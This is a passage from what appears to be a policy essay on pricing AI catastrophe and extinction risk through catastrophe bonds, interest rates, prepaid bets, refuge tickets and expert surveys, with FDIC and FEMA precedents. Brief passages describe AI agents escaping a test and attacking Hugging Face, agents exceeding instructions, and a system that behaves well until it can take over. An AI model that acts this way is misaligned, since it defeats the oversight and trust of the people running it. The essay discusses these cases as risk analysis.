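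The result holds even if surviving dollars are not all worth the same. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give a general version. If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still has value. A catastrophe bond's spread comes from such a comparison, between the bond and Treasury bills. Andrews and Farboodi add that money might also lose all its value in a world so rich that everyone could have whatever they wanted, so e is strictly the chance that money becomes worthless for any reason.

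### Between an ordinary disaster and extinction

Most of the AI disasters people worry about would be worse than a hurricane but would not end humanity. For these disasters, one effect raises a catastrophe bond's spread and another lowers it.

Each remaining dollar matters more to investors as their losses grow. In the model used earlier, with a risk aversion of 5, a dollar is worth 1.7 times as much as usual to an investor who has lost 10% of their wealth in a disaster, and 32 times as much to one who has lost half. Investors would therefore demand a very high return on a bond that loses money in such a disaster.

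But this holds only while someone can confirm the trigger and release the collateral, courts can enforce the contract, and the collateral keeps its value. If a government defaults on its debt or inflation wipes out the value of that debt, investors who held Treasury bills directly lose the same money as those who bought the catastrophe bond. Buyers of the bond therefore have no reason to demand extra spread for a loss they would have suffered anyway.

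A disaster's contribution to the spread is therefore roughly

chance of the disaster × value of a dollar × share of the collateral's value that survives and can change hands.

The table applies this to disasters that each have a 0.1% yearly chance. The surviving shares are invented.

| Investor's wealth destroyed | Value of a dollar | Share of collateral still usable | Added to the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
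| 1% | 1.05 | 100% | 0.11 points |
| 10% | 1.7 | 100% | 0.17 points |
| 30% | 5.9 | 80% | 0.48 points |
| 50% | 32 | 10% | 0.32 points |
| Everything, with extinction | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As the severity of a possible disaster increases, its contribution to the spread rises, peaks and then falls to zero. Nobody knows where the peak is, because it depends on which institutions would fail and when. An agency that saw the spread rise could not tell whether investors had become more worried about a 10% loss or a 30% one. If the spread fell, investors might have become less worried, or they might have come to expect a disaster so severe that the bond would stop functioning.

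A loss of $10 trillion is probably well below the peak. If the world's financial assets are worth $500 trillion, it would be a loss of about 2%, which makes a dollar worth only about 1.1 times as much. In the earlier example, this would raise the second developer's spread from 2.00% to 2.01%. Investors with most of their money in AI shares would lose more and charge more, but far less than 500 times as much.

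US government debt may be less independent of AI than the collateral arrangement assumes. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that Treasury yields fall on good AI news because faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, an AI disaster that ended hopes of faster growth could make Treasuries riskier just when the bond had to pay. The evidence is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US default around AI model releases.

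A contract could spread its collateral across several governments' debt and let an arbitrator in another country confirm the trigger. That would help in a disaster that mainly hit the United States, but less in one that hit every country at once.

### Real interest rates

The risk of extinction cancels out when investors compare two assets that pay on the same date, but it should affect interest rates, which are the price of having money now rather than later. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to forecast the arrival of very powerful AI.

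People who think they may be dead in twenty years have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. A simple version of the standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + (γ × expected growth) + e,

where impatience is how much people prefer spending now for its own sake, and γ is the risk aversion from the earlier sections. A yearly extinction chance of 1% adds about 1 percentage point to the rate. Over thirty years, that chance adds up to 26%.

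The main problem is that expected growth and expected extinction both raise the rate in this formula, because people who expect to be much richer in twenty years also have less reason to save. Chow and colleagues predict much higher rates if investors expect either AI that raises world growth above 30% a year or AI that causes human extinction. An agency could infer from high rates that investors expected something enormous, but not whether it was good or bad.

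Low rates are easier to interpret. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues argued that low 30- to 50-year rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or that markets were badly wrong about it.

Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He did not think it showed that markets expected an AI transformation soon.

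With impatience of 0.75% and γ = 1, an interest rate of 2.75% fits either 2% growth and no extinction risk or 1% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it fits 1% growth and no extinction risk. Halperin said that even growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates, so an extinction chance of a few tenths of a percent a year would be even harder to detect.

Many other things move the rate. Halperin attributed most of its rise since the pandemic, 3 to 4 points, to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and said borrowing for data centres was probably pushing it up as well. A Reuters column attributed rising long-term yields to AI spending plans and oil prices. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a Federal Reserve governor who argued that tariffs were pushing the underlying rate down.

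An agency might hope to avoid this problem by watching how interest rates react to AI news. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that Treasury yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In their simplest model, an average release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or some of both.

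It would be strange if news of faster AI progress made investors less worried about extinction each time. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether a change in that worry could fully explain the bond market's reaction by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones of the same maturity. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability alone should leave the ratio of their prices the same. The ratio changed at longer maturities, so something else also affected prices.

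Economists do not even agree on which way rates should go:

- Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that rates could rise to between 10% and 16% because households compete for the wealth that will decide how much AI labour they control.
- Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, uses a different model in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls close to zero. He advises caution in reading bond yields as a signal of what markets expect from AI.
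- Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

Chow and colleagues' new evidence is also about growth. For the link between the risk of death and saving, they review earlier studies of mortality and catastrophe risk. But people may prepare for extinction differently from how they save when only their own lives are in danger. Some might keep saving in case they survive, or spend their money trying to prevent the disaster.

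### Bets paid in advance

Someone who bets that the world will end could never collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid first when he took the other side of such a bet in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). He gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky can spend the money in the meantime, and will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

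If Yudkowsky could have borrowed the $100 elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would have owed $129 in 2030. The bet cost him less on average only if he thought the chance of extinction by then was above 35%, because 65% of $200 is about $129.

But if Yudkowsky's alternative was a loan at 5.5%, he would have owed $200 anyway, and the bet would suit him at any probability of the world ending above zero. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes it as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Caplan also says he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect whatever the cause. The contract's reference to AI therefore doesn't affect the price.

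A bet paid in advance is in effect a personal loan, because every loan goes unpaid if the world ends. A regulator would learn the same thing from it as from interest rates, with the added problem that the borrower might not repay. A borrower who sets aside $200 to repay Caplan has no extra money to enjoy before the end, but one who spends everything may be unable to pay in 2030. The lender has to charge for that risk, and for large sums the charge could easily exceed any charge for the risk of extinction.

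The bets so far have also been tiny. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says that nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colburn took $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, also in 2030. If Colburn could instead borrow at 2%, he would need to put the chance of extinction in under four years at about 46% to break even on the bet. Caplan thinks people with such fears would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years if they took their view seriously, but he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

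That is a fair challenge, but people also bet for other reasons. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to say in the announcement that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets to help save the world. Whether or not he was joking, someone who bets partly to make a public point will accept worse terms than their beliefs justify, so an agency can't infer those beliefs from the terms.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more, though it calls this approach indirect and imperfect. For example, an agency could sell a note that paid out in 2030 according to how high a panel of experts then thought the risk of extinction was. Investors could collect while they were still alive, which neither a bond nor a loan allows. But the note's price would depend on what investors expected the panel to think.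 If the panel was likely to be wrong, well-informed investors would make money by predicting its mistake.

### Refuge tickets

In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes trading tickets to a shelter, which would stay valuable until very near the end. The shelter, perhaps in a mine, would have years of food and power. Experts would live there permanently, and some places would be open to the public. A ticket would give its holder one of these places for a given period. The more people feared a disaster during that period, the more they would pay for a ticket.

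Ticket prices would also rise when people became richer or interest rates fell. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson corrects for this by pairing each refuge with a resort that is equally basic but offers little protection, and measuring danger by how many resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket. He estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

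Suppose a month's stay costs $500 at the resort and $700 at the refuge. The extra $200 equals the chance that the refuge will have to close its doors to outsiders that month, multiplied by what a place inside would then be worth to the buyer. The chance is 0.02% if a place is worth $1 million, but 0.002% if it is worth $10 million. We can't work out the chance from the $200 alone, and a bond's spread is hard to interpret for the same reason.

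Hanson thinks the tickets would be most useful for comparing policies. The refuge could sell one set of tickets valid only if a government adopted a certain policy, and another valid only if it did not. If a refuge ticket traded for 1.6 resort tickets with the policy and 1.3 without it, buyers would seem to think the policy made a disaster more likely. The value of a place in the refuge would matter less for this comparison, provided it was about the same in both cases. An agency could compare two rules for AI developers this way without knowing the exact chance of a disaster under either.

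One reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied that prices would still be useful if the refuge had a substantial chance of honouring the tickets. Confiscation would distort the comparison between policies only if it were more likely under one policy than the other. His design also includes lower-priority spare tickets, in case some holders cannot reach the refuge in time.

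The most important objection for AI is that a refuge may not work. A sealed shelter could protect people from a pandemic designed with an AI model's help, but it might not protect them from an AI system trying to kill everyone. If buyers expected the refuge to fail in that disaster, they would pay no more for a ticket to it than for one to the resort, and ticket prices would not reflect the risk of extinction, just as bond prices don't.

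### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

An agency could also price the disasters that bonds can cover and extrapolate to larger ones. The usual tool is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the size of a loss divides its probability by the same number.

Suppose two AI bonds, with their loads removed, imply a yearly chance of 2% for losses above $1 billion and 0.5% for losses above $10 billion. The chance falls by a factor of four for a tenfold increase in size. From $10 billion to $10 trillion there are three more such increases, so

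chance of a loss above $10 trillion = 0.5% / (4 × 4 × 4) = about 0.008%.

The table shows what happens if the chance of the smaller loss is a little different.

| Chance above $1 billion | Chance above $10 billion | Chance falls each time by a factor of | Chance above $10 trillion | Equivalent to once every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 3 | 0.019% | 5,400 years |
| 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 0.008% | 12,800 years |
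| 3% | 0.5% | 6 | 0.002% | 43,200 years |

Doubling the first figure from 1.5% to 3% divides the final estimate by eight. The direction of this change is also odd, because if investors became more worried about $1 billion disasters and nothing else changed, the agency would conclude that $10 trillion disasters had become less likely.

The estimate is even more sensitive to the second figure. If the chance of a loss above $10 billion is 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the estimate falls to 0.003%. If it is 0.6%, the estimate rises to 0.016%. Bond prices can't determine that chance to within a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose the two bonds sell at spreads of 6% and 2%, and the correct multiples are 3 and 4, because safer bonds usually have higher ones. An agency that used 3 for both would put the chance of the larger loss at 0.67%, and its final estimate would be 0.025%, three times too high.

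These errors affect most of the expected damage. On the original figures, the layer from $1 billion to $10 billion has an expected loss of about $75 million a year. The layers from $10 billion to $10 trillion, which have no prices, have an expected loss of about $1.8 billion a year.

Extinction doesn't fit on the curve because it has no agreed dollar value. An agency would have to choose a dollar loss to represent it, and its estimate of the risk would depend on that choice.

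### Whether large and small disasters share causes

Extrapolating from small disasters to very large ones is reasonable if the large ones start the same way and go further. Large earthquakes mostly come from the same process as small ones, so counting small earthquakes helps estimate how often large ones happen. If the largest AI disasters have causes of their own, smaller ones are little help in estimating their risk.

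Suppose there is a 0.1% yearly chance that an AI system escapes all human control, and that this always costs more than $10 trillion. Ordinary AI accidents and attacks account for the rest of the 2% and the 0.5%. The two bonds pay out in the same share of years as before, so their prices stay the same unless the load changes. The agency's estimate is still 0.008%, but the true figure is at least 0.1%, more than twelve times as high.

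The incidents of 2026 give some support to the idea that smaller AI disasters and far larger ones share causes. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face together. The damage seems to have been small, but weak isolation and agents that exceed their instructions could also lead to a far worse disaster if the agents were more capable. Fixing those faults should make disasters of both sizes less likely.

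Other routes to extinction might come without warning of this kind. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would cause no smaller losses first, so its developer might have an excellent safety record and pay a low spread until the takeover.

Weil had earlier proposed that courts award extra damages for harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones, so that developers would have a reason to prevent both. Trout raised a similar doubt about that proposal, arguing that such harms might be hard to find and that courts' estimates of the correlation would be improvised and vary widely. An agency that extrapolated from bond prices would need to estimate the same correlation.

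Reti and Weil's claim that AI bonds would make "extinction-level scenarios" less likely also depends on extinction and insured disasters sharing causes. Under their proposal, developers that take safety measures would pay a lower coupon. Suppose a developer with a $100 million bond can fund only one of two projects. Better isolation of its agents would cut the chance of an insured disaster from 2% to 1.5%. Research on detecting models that hide their intentions would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. Before any load, the isolation project would save the developer about $500,000 a year in spread, while the research would save it about $10,000 by the formula p/(1 − e).

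The bond still helps if better isolation also prevents some extinctions. Otherwise it could do harm by drawing money and staff away from the research. Reti and Weil's safety index could correct this by giving credit for such research, but whoever wrote the index would set the reward, and investors would have no financial reason to check whether the research worked.

An agency can at least examine the assumption before relying on it. It could list the main routes to a loss above $10 trillion and ask experts which of them would probably cause a loss of $1 billion to $10 billion first. If the experts thought that 60% of the risk came from such routes, the agency could treat the extrapolated 0.008% as 60% of the total, which would then be about 0.013%. The other 40% would be based on the experts' judgment rather than on a market price.

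## Turning a bond price into a premium for a developer

A government that insures AI developers would probably cap its cover far below $10 trillion, so it would not need to extrapolate as far. For example, an agency might cover developers' liabilities from $1 billion to $10 billion, while a catastrophe bond covers the layer just below, from $500 million to $1 billion.

### From the spread to a yearly charge

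The agency could calculate its premiums in five steps:

1. Find a bond on the layer below the government's, or require developers to sell one.
2. Take the load out of the bond's spread, which leaves the investors' expected loss.
3. Extend the loss curve upward to estimate the government's own expected loss.
4. Divide that total among the developers.
5. Add a charge for the risks that investors have not priced.

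Say five developers share one $500 million bond with a spread of 12%. Together they pay investors $60 million a year, more than the $50 million that Reti and Weil thought five developers could afford. If the spread is five times the expected loss, the expected loss is 2.4% of principal, or $12 million a year.

The third step needs a power law. With an exponent of 0.6, a loss ten times as large is about a quarter as likely. With an exponent of 1, it is a tenth as likely. A layer's expected loss is the area under this curve between the bottom and the top of the layer, so for an exponent of 0.6, with losses in billions of dollars,

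government's expected loss = bond's expected loss × (10^0.4 − 1^0.4) / (1^0.4 − 0.5^0.4).

The fraction is 6.24, so $12 million becomes about $75 million. With an exponent of 1, the fraction is ln(10)/ln(2), or 3.32, and the result is about $40 million. The table repeats the calculation for other multiples.

| Multiple | Bond's expected loss | Government's expected loss, exponent 0.6 | Government's expected loss, exponent 1 |
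| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $30 million | $187 million | $100 million |
| 5 | $12 million | $75 million | $40 million |
| 8.5 | $7 million | $44 million | $23 million |

The same bond price can thus lead to yearly premiums that differ eightfold. A factor of about four comes from the choice of multiple, and a factor of about two from the choice of exponent.

If the agency sold the bond in two halves, one for losses from $500 million to $750 million and one for the rest, it could estimate the exponent from their prices only if it knew both multiples very precisely. The lower half's expected loss would be 1.23 times the upper half's with an exponent of 0.6, and 1.41 times with an exponent of 1. The two riskier classes of Beazley's 2025 cyber bond had multiples of 5.1 and 6.9, and a gap of that size would hide the difference.

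The agency still has to charge a single premium. If it considers all six results equally likely, it should charge their average, $78 million, because that is what it needs to break even in the long run. Charging the median, about $60 million, would leave taxpayers with a loss on average, because the highest estimates are far above the rest. Weighting the results equally is a judgement, and the agency should publish the weights it uses.

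All these figures assume that the bond and the government pay out in the same disasters. Suppose instead that the bond paid only if a court made an award before maturity, and so failed to pay in four disasters out of five, while the government paid however late the award came. The agency would then have to multiply its estimate by five.

### Whether the government should keep part of the load

The $75 million in the middle row is only the expected loss. If the agency charged five times the expected loss for its layer, as investors do for theirs, it would collect $375 million.

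A government has less need for most of this load. It doesn't have to resell its position, and it can borrow after a disaster instead of holding the whole payout in advance. MMC Enterprise Risk's *Reinsurance Feasibility Study* (2001) made a similar point about the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. It estimated that for a layer with an expected loss of 1%, reinsurers would want at least 2% and probably close to 4%, partly because they need a higher return on capital than the FDIC does.

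The government does have a reason to charge for the part of the load that compensates investors for losing money at a bad time, because taxpayers would also be poorer if an AI disaster brought down the stock market. In the lower-risk split of a 12% spread given earlier, this part was 2.6 points and the expected loss was 2.4 points. Charging for both and dropping the rest of the load would give a total of about $156 million.

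Keeping the load in the premium also affects how much developers spend on safety. A developer whose premium equals its expected loss saves a dollar for every dollar of expected government losses it prevents, which is the right incentive for that layer. If the premium were five times the expected loss, the developer would save five dollars instead, and it might spend $3 million on a measure that prevents only $1 million of expected losses. A fixed charge that didn't depend on the developer's actions would raise revenue without encouraging this overspending.

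There is still a practical argument for keeping some of the load. If government cover costs a fifth as much as the bond for the same expected loss, developers will lobby for the government cover to start at $500 million instead of $1 billion, and the agency will lose the price it depends on. I think fixing the starting point in law would protect that price better, since a higher premium would only weaken the reason to lobby.

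### Dividing the total among developers

If each developer has its own bond with the same terms, the agency can divide the total in proportion to the bonds' expected losses. If developers share a bond, the agency needs another measure of each developer's risk.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests a formula that uses computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models and its revenue from AI. It is modeled on how the FDIC combines financial and risk measures to set banks' assessments. After a disaster, the formula would divide among the other developers whatever the responsible one could not pay, but an agency could also use it to set premiums.

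All three inputs measure size. A developer could reduce its share by shrinking but not by improving its security, which is the fault Trout found in the fees for nuclear plants. The number of parameters is an especially poor guide to risk. Friedman himself warns that a rule based on a fixed parameter threshold could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may reach the same capabilities at a smaller size.

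The agency could multiply size by a risk weight from an audit. The weights below are invented, and the total is $75 million.

| Developer | Share of computing power | Risk weight | Fee by computing power alone | Fee with risk weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 0.5 | $22.5 million | $11.0 million |
| B | 25% | 1 | $18.8 million | $18.3 million |
| C | 20% | 1 | $15.0 million | $14.6 million |
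| D | 15% | 1.5 | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |
| E | 10% | 2 | $7.5 million | $14.6 million |

The weights halve the largest developer's fee and nearly double the smallest one's. They also imply that E is four times as dangerous as A per unit of computing power, but the shared bond provides no evidence for that. If A and E each sold a small separate bond, the agency could compare the two spreads to see whether investors agreed.

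Because the total is fixed, when one developer improves its safety, the others pay more. Before A improved its safety, its weight was 1, and it paid $19.1 million while B paid $16.0 million. After the improvement, B pays $2.3 million more, though it has done nothing wrong. If all five developers halved their risk together, nobody's fee would change until the bond's price did. The agency should therefore lower the total when the weights fall, then check the new total against the next bond sale.

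It could also collect part of the money after a disaster, when the size of the loss is known. The FDIC has this power over banks. According to its *Privatizing Deposit Insurance* (2007), the agency must use a special charge on the industry to recover the extra cost of rescuing a bank whose failure threatens the financial system. If there were five AI developers and one was bankrupt, the other four would each owe up to $2.25 billion for a loss that used up the government's layer. The bill might bankrupt some of them too, so the levy could replace only part of the premium.

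### Charging for what investors have not priced

Damage could exceed $10 billion, where the government's layer ends, and taxpayers already carry some of the risk above that level because of the implicit promise of relief that Trout describes. With a multiple of 5, the expected loss between $10 billion and $10 trillion is about $1.8 billion a year if the exponent is 0.6, and about $120 million a year if it is 1. Both figures are larger than the premium for the layer the agency insures.

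Bond prices can't show which is right, so a charge for these losses would rest on expert judgement. The agency should list it separately on the bill, because developers and legislators might otherwise think investors had endorsed the whole sum. A charge for extinction risk could not be an insurance premium, because no payout would follow. It would be a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it may do to others. Trout says his whole programme can be seen as such a tax.

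The charge would improve safety only if it fell when a developer reduced these risks, or if the money paid for research that reduced them. Trout would spend it on research through quadratic financing, in which the government adds more to private contributions when a project has more contributors. The standard formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project on detecting deceptive models, it would receive $25 million, $20 million of it from the fund. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the fund would add nothing. This favours research that every developer needs but none would pay for by itself. Developers could abuse the system by funding each other's projects or by splitting one contribution among several names, so Trout would add safeguards against both.

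### The FDIC's attempts to buy a price

Public insurers have tried to learn from market prices before. From 1933, the FDIC had to charge every bank the same rate, so safe banks subsidised risky ones. A 1991 law required it to base premiums on risk. The law also allowed the FDIC to buy private reinsurance for up to 10% of its loss on any bank, and to base that bank's premium on the cost of that reinsurance. The US Treasury had wanted "just enough private reinsurance to serve as an overall price-indicator".

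The FDIC's *Private Reinsurance Feasibility Study* (1993) describes the ideal version of this conversion. A reinsurer agrees to bear 10% of the FDIC's loss if a particular bank fails. The FDIC multiplies the reinsurer's premium by ten and charges the bank the result. Because the reinsurer shares the FDIC's own losses, the FDIC doesn't have to extrapolate from the price of one layer of losses to the price of another.

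The study also gives two reasons the price might be wrong. Reinsurers that could cancel easily would charge too little to reflect the FDIC's long-term commitment. Reinsurers that feared the FDIC would handle a failed bank badly would charge too much. An AI agency would have the second problem if its own decisions, such as how quickly it ordered a model's withdrawal, affected the size of the loss. The FDIC concluded that the prices might still show which banks were riskier, even if it could not charge the banks those prices directly.

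To get such a ranking, it proposed that each reinsurer quote a rate for every bank it was willing to cover, with the lowest bidder winning each bank. Reinsurers would not know in advance which banks they would win, so they could not allow for diversification in their bids. Bidding on groups of banks would solve that, but it would hide the differences between the banks in each group.

The first request for comments drew only 35 letters. Eleven respondents saw merit in private reinsurance, and 14 opposed it or had serious reservations. Firms were reluctant to spend time on a product that might never exist. According to American Banker's *FDIC Study Backs Reinsuring Funds*, the subject was then largely dropped until the FDIC paid $300,000 for the 2001 study.

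This time the consultants approached 28 reinsurers and heard back from 21. MMC Enterprise Risk estimated that the reinsurers might provide more than $5 billion of cover, but only above a large amount of losses that the FDIC would bear itself. They were willing to price the risk of bank failures across the industry or across groups of banks, but not for individual banks, which they considered too complex, opaque and quick to change. They also could not see bank examiners' confidential ratings, which predict failures better than financial data alone.

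AI investors would be in a similar position, because they wouldn't have the developers' unpublished test results. They might therefore give an agency a usable price for the industry's total risk but not for each developer's share. They might do better than this, though, because a fund can study five developers more closely than a reinsurer can study 10,000 banks.

The consultants recommended a trial purchase of $1 billion to $2 billion. They advised against placing it with only two or three reinsurers, because people would not accept the result as a market price. In 2007, sixteen years after Congress authorised the idea, the FDIC wrote that the study had shown limited interest on terms the FDIC could accept. Its review reported no purchase, and the idea had not produced a premium.

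### Reading bank risk from subordinated debt

Another proposal was to use securities that banks already sold. A failed bank repays its subordinated debt only after its depositors, so investors in that debt lose money before the deposit insurer does. If they think a bank has become riskier, they demand a higher yield, and the insurer could raise the bank's premium in response.

The 1993 study acknowledged this possibility but noted that the vast majority of banks had no publicly traded securities. It also warned that investors' interests could differ from the insurer's. The government may also protect the creditors of large banks to prevent a wider crisis, and investors who expect this will accept a low yield even from a risky bank.

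An agency could look at AI developers' ordinary corporate bonds in the same way for free, but a rise in the yield would be weak evidence of how dangerous the models were. A developer can also default because customers leave or data centres cost too much, and these risks probably affect the yield far more than the chance of a catastrophe does.

### Flood and terrorism bonds

The US flood insurance programme has gone further than the FDIC and bought the protection. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the programme, has sponsored catastrophe bonds through a vehicle called FloodSmart Re since 2018. Intelligent Insurer's *FEMA grows NFIP flood reinsurance to $2.12bn with new $300m cat bond* (2019) reports a first bond of $500 million and a second of $300 million. FEMA's *Learn How Reinsurance Works* lists the terms of later bonds. The table compares some of them with the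 traditional reinsurance that FEMA bought in 2025. The cover and the percentages for 2023 and 2025 are calculated from FEMA's layers.

| Purchase | Cover | First-year premium | Premium as a share of cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bond, 2019 | $300 million | $32 million | 10.7% |
| Bond, 2023 | $275 million | $50.4 million | 18.3% |
| Bond, 2024 | $575 million | $88.4 million | 15.4% |
| Reinsurance, 2025 | $758 million | $139.9 million | 18.5% |

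These prices can't show whether floods became more likely, because the layers changed from one purchase to the next. FEMA bought the cover to share losses with private investors. FEMA (2024) said the 2024 bond was meant to strengthen the programme's finances and encourage private firms to help manage flood risk. Neither aim requires FEMA to use the bond's price to set homeowners' premiums.

Establishing the final loss can also take a long time. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, Artemis reported that notes covering losses above $7 billion might lose some principal, but only after the programme had finalised its loss estimate. Two classes of the 2022 bond had their maturity dates extended to February 2026.

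FEMA's bonds suggest a better bond design for an AI agency. Each covers a small share of a high layer, such as 10% of losses between $8 billion and $9 billion. An AI agency could sponsor a $90 million bond that covered 1% of its own layer, from $1 billion to $10 billion. The agency would then have a price for the risk it insures and would not need to guess the exponent.

In the middle case above, such a bond would have an expected loss of about 0.8%. Beazley's safest cyber class in 2025 had almost the same expected loss and paid a spread of 7%. At that spread, the agency would pay investors $6.3 million a year and recover about $750,000 a year on average. This is much cheaper than the developers' bond, at $60 million a year, but it provides far less money for victims. The agency would still have to choose a multiple, and multiples on remote layers vary widely.

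The agency would also have to update the multiple as market conditions changed. Artemis reports that prices for layers above Florida's state hurricane fund fell by about 15–20% at the June 2026 renewal. If extra capital lowered the spread on the developers' bond by 18% and the agency kept its multiple at 5, the total premium would drop from $75 million to about $61 million even though the risk from AI had not changed.

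The arrangement at Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurer backed by the British Treasury, is closer to the one proposed for AI. Pool Re's catastrophe bonds help cover losses from an attack before the Treasury has to pay. There is no public sign that Pool Re or the Treasury used the bonds' spread to set the premiums insurers pay. Of these precedents, only the FDIC's was designed to turn a market price into a premium, and it never reached that stage.

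### Comparing the bond with a survey of experts

Trout instead proposes surveying experts who know more about AI than bond investors do. An agency would put a value on each kind of disaster, and the experts would estimate probabilities, such as how likely a given disaster is within a set period for a model trained with a certain amount of computing power. The scale of fees would stay fixed until the next survey, perhaps a year later.

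Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, each expert also predicts how the others will answer, and answers that prove more common than predicted are rewarded. If 20% of experts choose "between 1% and 5%" when the average prediction was 10%, that answer scores the logarithm of 20/10, about 0.69. An answer that 40% choose when the average prediction was 50% scores about −0.22, even though more experts chose it. An expert with an unusual opinion can therefore earn more by reporting it than by giving a more popular answer.

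Developers still have a reason to understate the risk, because their answers affect their fees. Trout suggests paying much larger rewards or excluding a developer's answers when the agency calculates that developer's fee. Excluding them would give developers a reason to exaggerate their competitors' risks instead. Trout also proposes making sure that most respondents are independent experts, fining collusion and rewarding whistleblowers.

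The table compares the survey with the developers' bond. Its cost assumes 200 experts paid $10,000 each.

| | Bond | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main source of knowledge | Investors and their advisers | Developers and independent experts |
| Largest disaster it can price | The top of the bond's layer | Any, including extinction |
| Yearly cost | $48 million more than investors pay out on average | $2 million |
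| Money for victims | Up to $500 million | None |
| Penalty for an honest mistake | Lost principal, if a disaster happens | None |

The survey is cheaper and can cover more. It also lets a developer report what its secret test results imply about the risk without revealing the results. But the truth serum rewards honesty, not accuracy, so if most experts share a mistaken belief, they can all do well by reporting it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. With the bond, investors who misjudge the risk can lose money, but if the disaster is rare, that may take decades.

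Each method can help where the other is weakest. Suppose the bond's spread is 12%. If the experts put its expected loss at 3%, the multiple is 4, which is normal for an unfamiliar risk. If they put it at 0.3%, the multiple is 40, far above any recorded earlier, and the agency should check whether developers have understated the risk or investors are worried about false alarms. If they put it at 10%, the multiple is only 1.2, and investors may know less than the experts or expect the trigger to miss most disasters.

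The agency could also get the exponent by asking experts what share of AI disasters above $1 billion would exceed $10 billion. An answer of 25% would give an exponent of 0.6, and 10% would give an exponent of 1.

The agency should run the survey before the bond sale. The truth serum works only if respondents use their own knowledge to predict each other's answers, so Trout would bar them from running private surveys just beforehand. A published bond price could cause the same problem, because respondents might all expect answers close to it.

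### What an expected rescue does to the price

A developer that expects a bailout to limit its losses has less reason to prevent a disaster, an effect Trout calls charity hazard. The real risk therefore rises, but the price of the developer's bond may fall.

This can happen when the bond covers the damages that courts order the developer to pay. Suppose that in half of all disasters the government compensates victims directly before they sue, and the developer's liability never reaches $500 million. Investors' expected loss then falls from 2.4% to 1.2%, and at a multiple of 5 the spread falls from 12% to 6%. An agency following the five steps would cut its total premium from $75 million to $37 million. But the government now also pays half of the losses in the bond's layer, so its expected cost rises to at least $81 million.

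Governments can act much faster than courts. The FDIC notes that Congress passed a $15 billion package for the airlines ten days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It thinks a government is unlikely to let a company fail if that would threaten the whole economy. Investors in AI bonds would presumably reason the same way about a developer whose models much of the economy relied on.

A measured trigger avoids part of the problem, because investors lose their money whether or not the government helps the victims. But the expected rescue could still lower the load. If investors thought the government would support AI companies after a disaster, they would expect AI shares to fall less, so a dollar would be worth less to them then. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of a disaster, reducing the value of that dollar from 3 to 2 lowers the spread from 5.8% to 3.9%.

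Formal cover above $1 billion distorts the price less than an informal promise of rescue, because the bond still pays for everything up to $1 billion and investors lose as much as before. If the cover makes developers careless about larger disasters and this also causes more small ones, the spread should rise, as the agency would want. To keep a rescue from distorting the price, the law could require the bond to pay before any public money is spent, and the contract could count government relief to victims as part of the developer's loss.

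### Minimum conditions for relying on a price

An agency that cannot meet all of the following conditions should set the total premium from expert estimates instead of bond prices. It could still use bond prices to compare developers or decide when to inspect them.

- **Trigger:** Every developer's bond uses the same trigger, and the agency has an estimate of how many of the disasters it insures would set it off.
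- **Order of payment:** The law says who pays first, and government relief cannot reduce the bond's payout.
- **Buyers:** The bond has at least ten independent buyers, and the bank's order list shows that no single buyer's withdrawal would have moved the spread by more than a percentage point.
- **Age of the price:** It comes from a sale, a trade or a firm offer in the past six months.
- **Multiple and exponent:** The agency chose a range for both before it saw the spread, and it publishes the premiums at both ends of the range.
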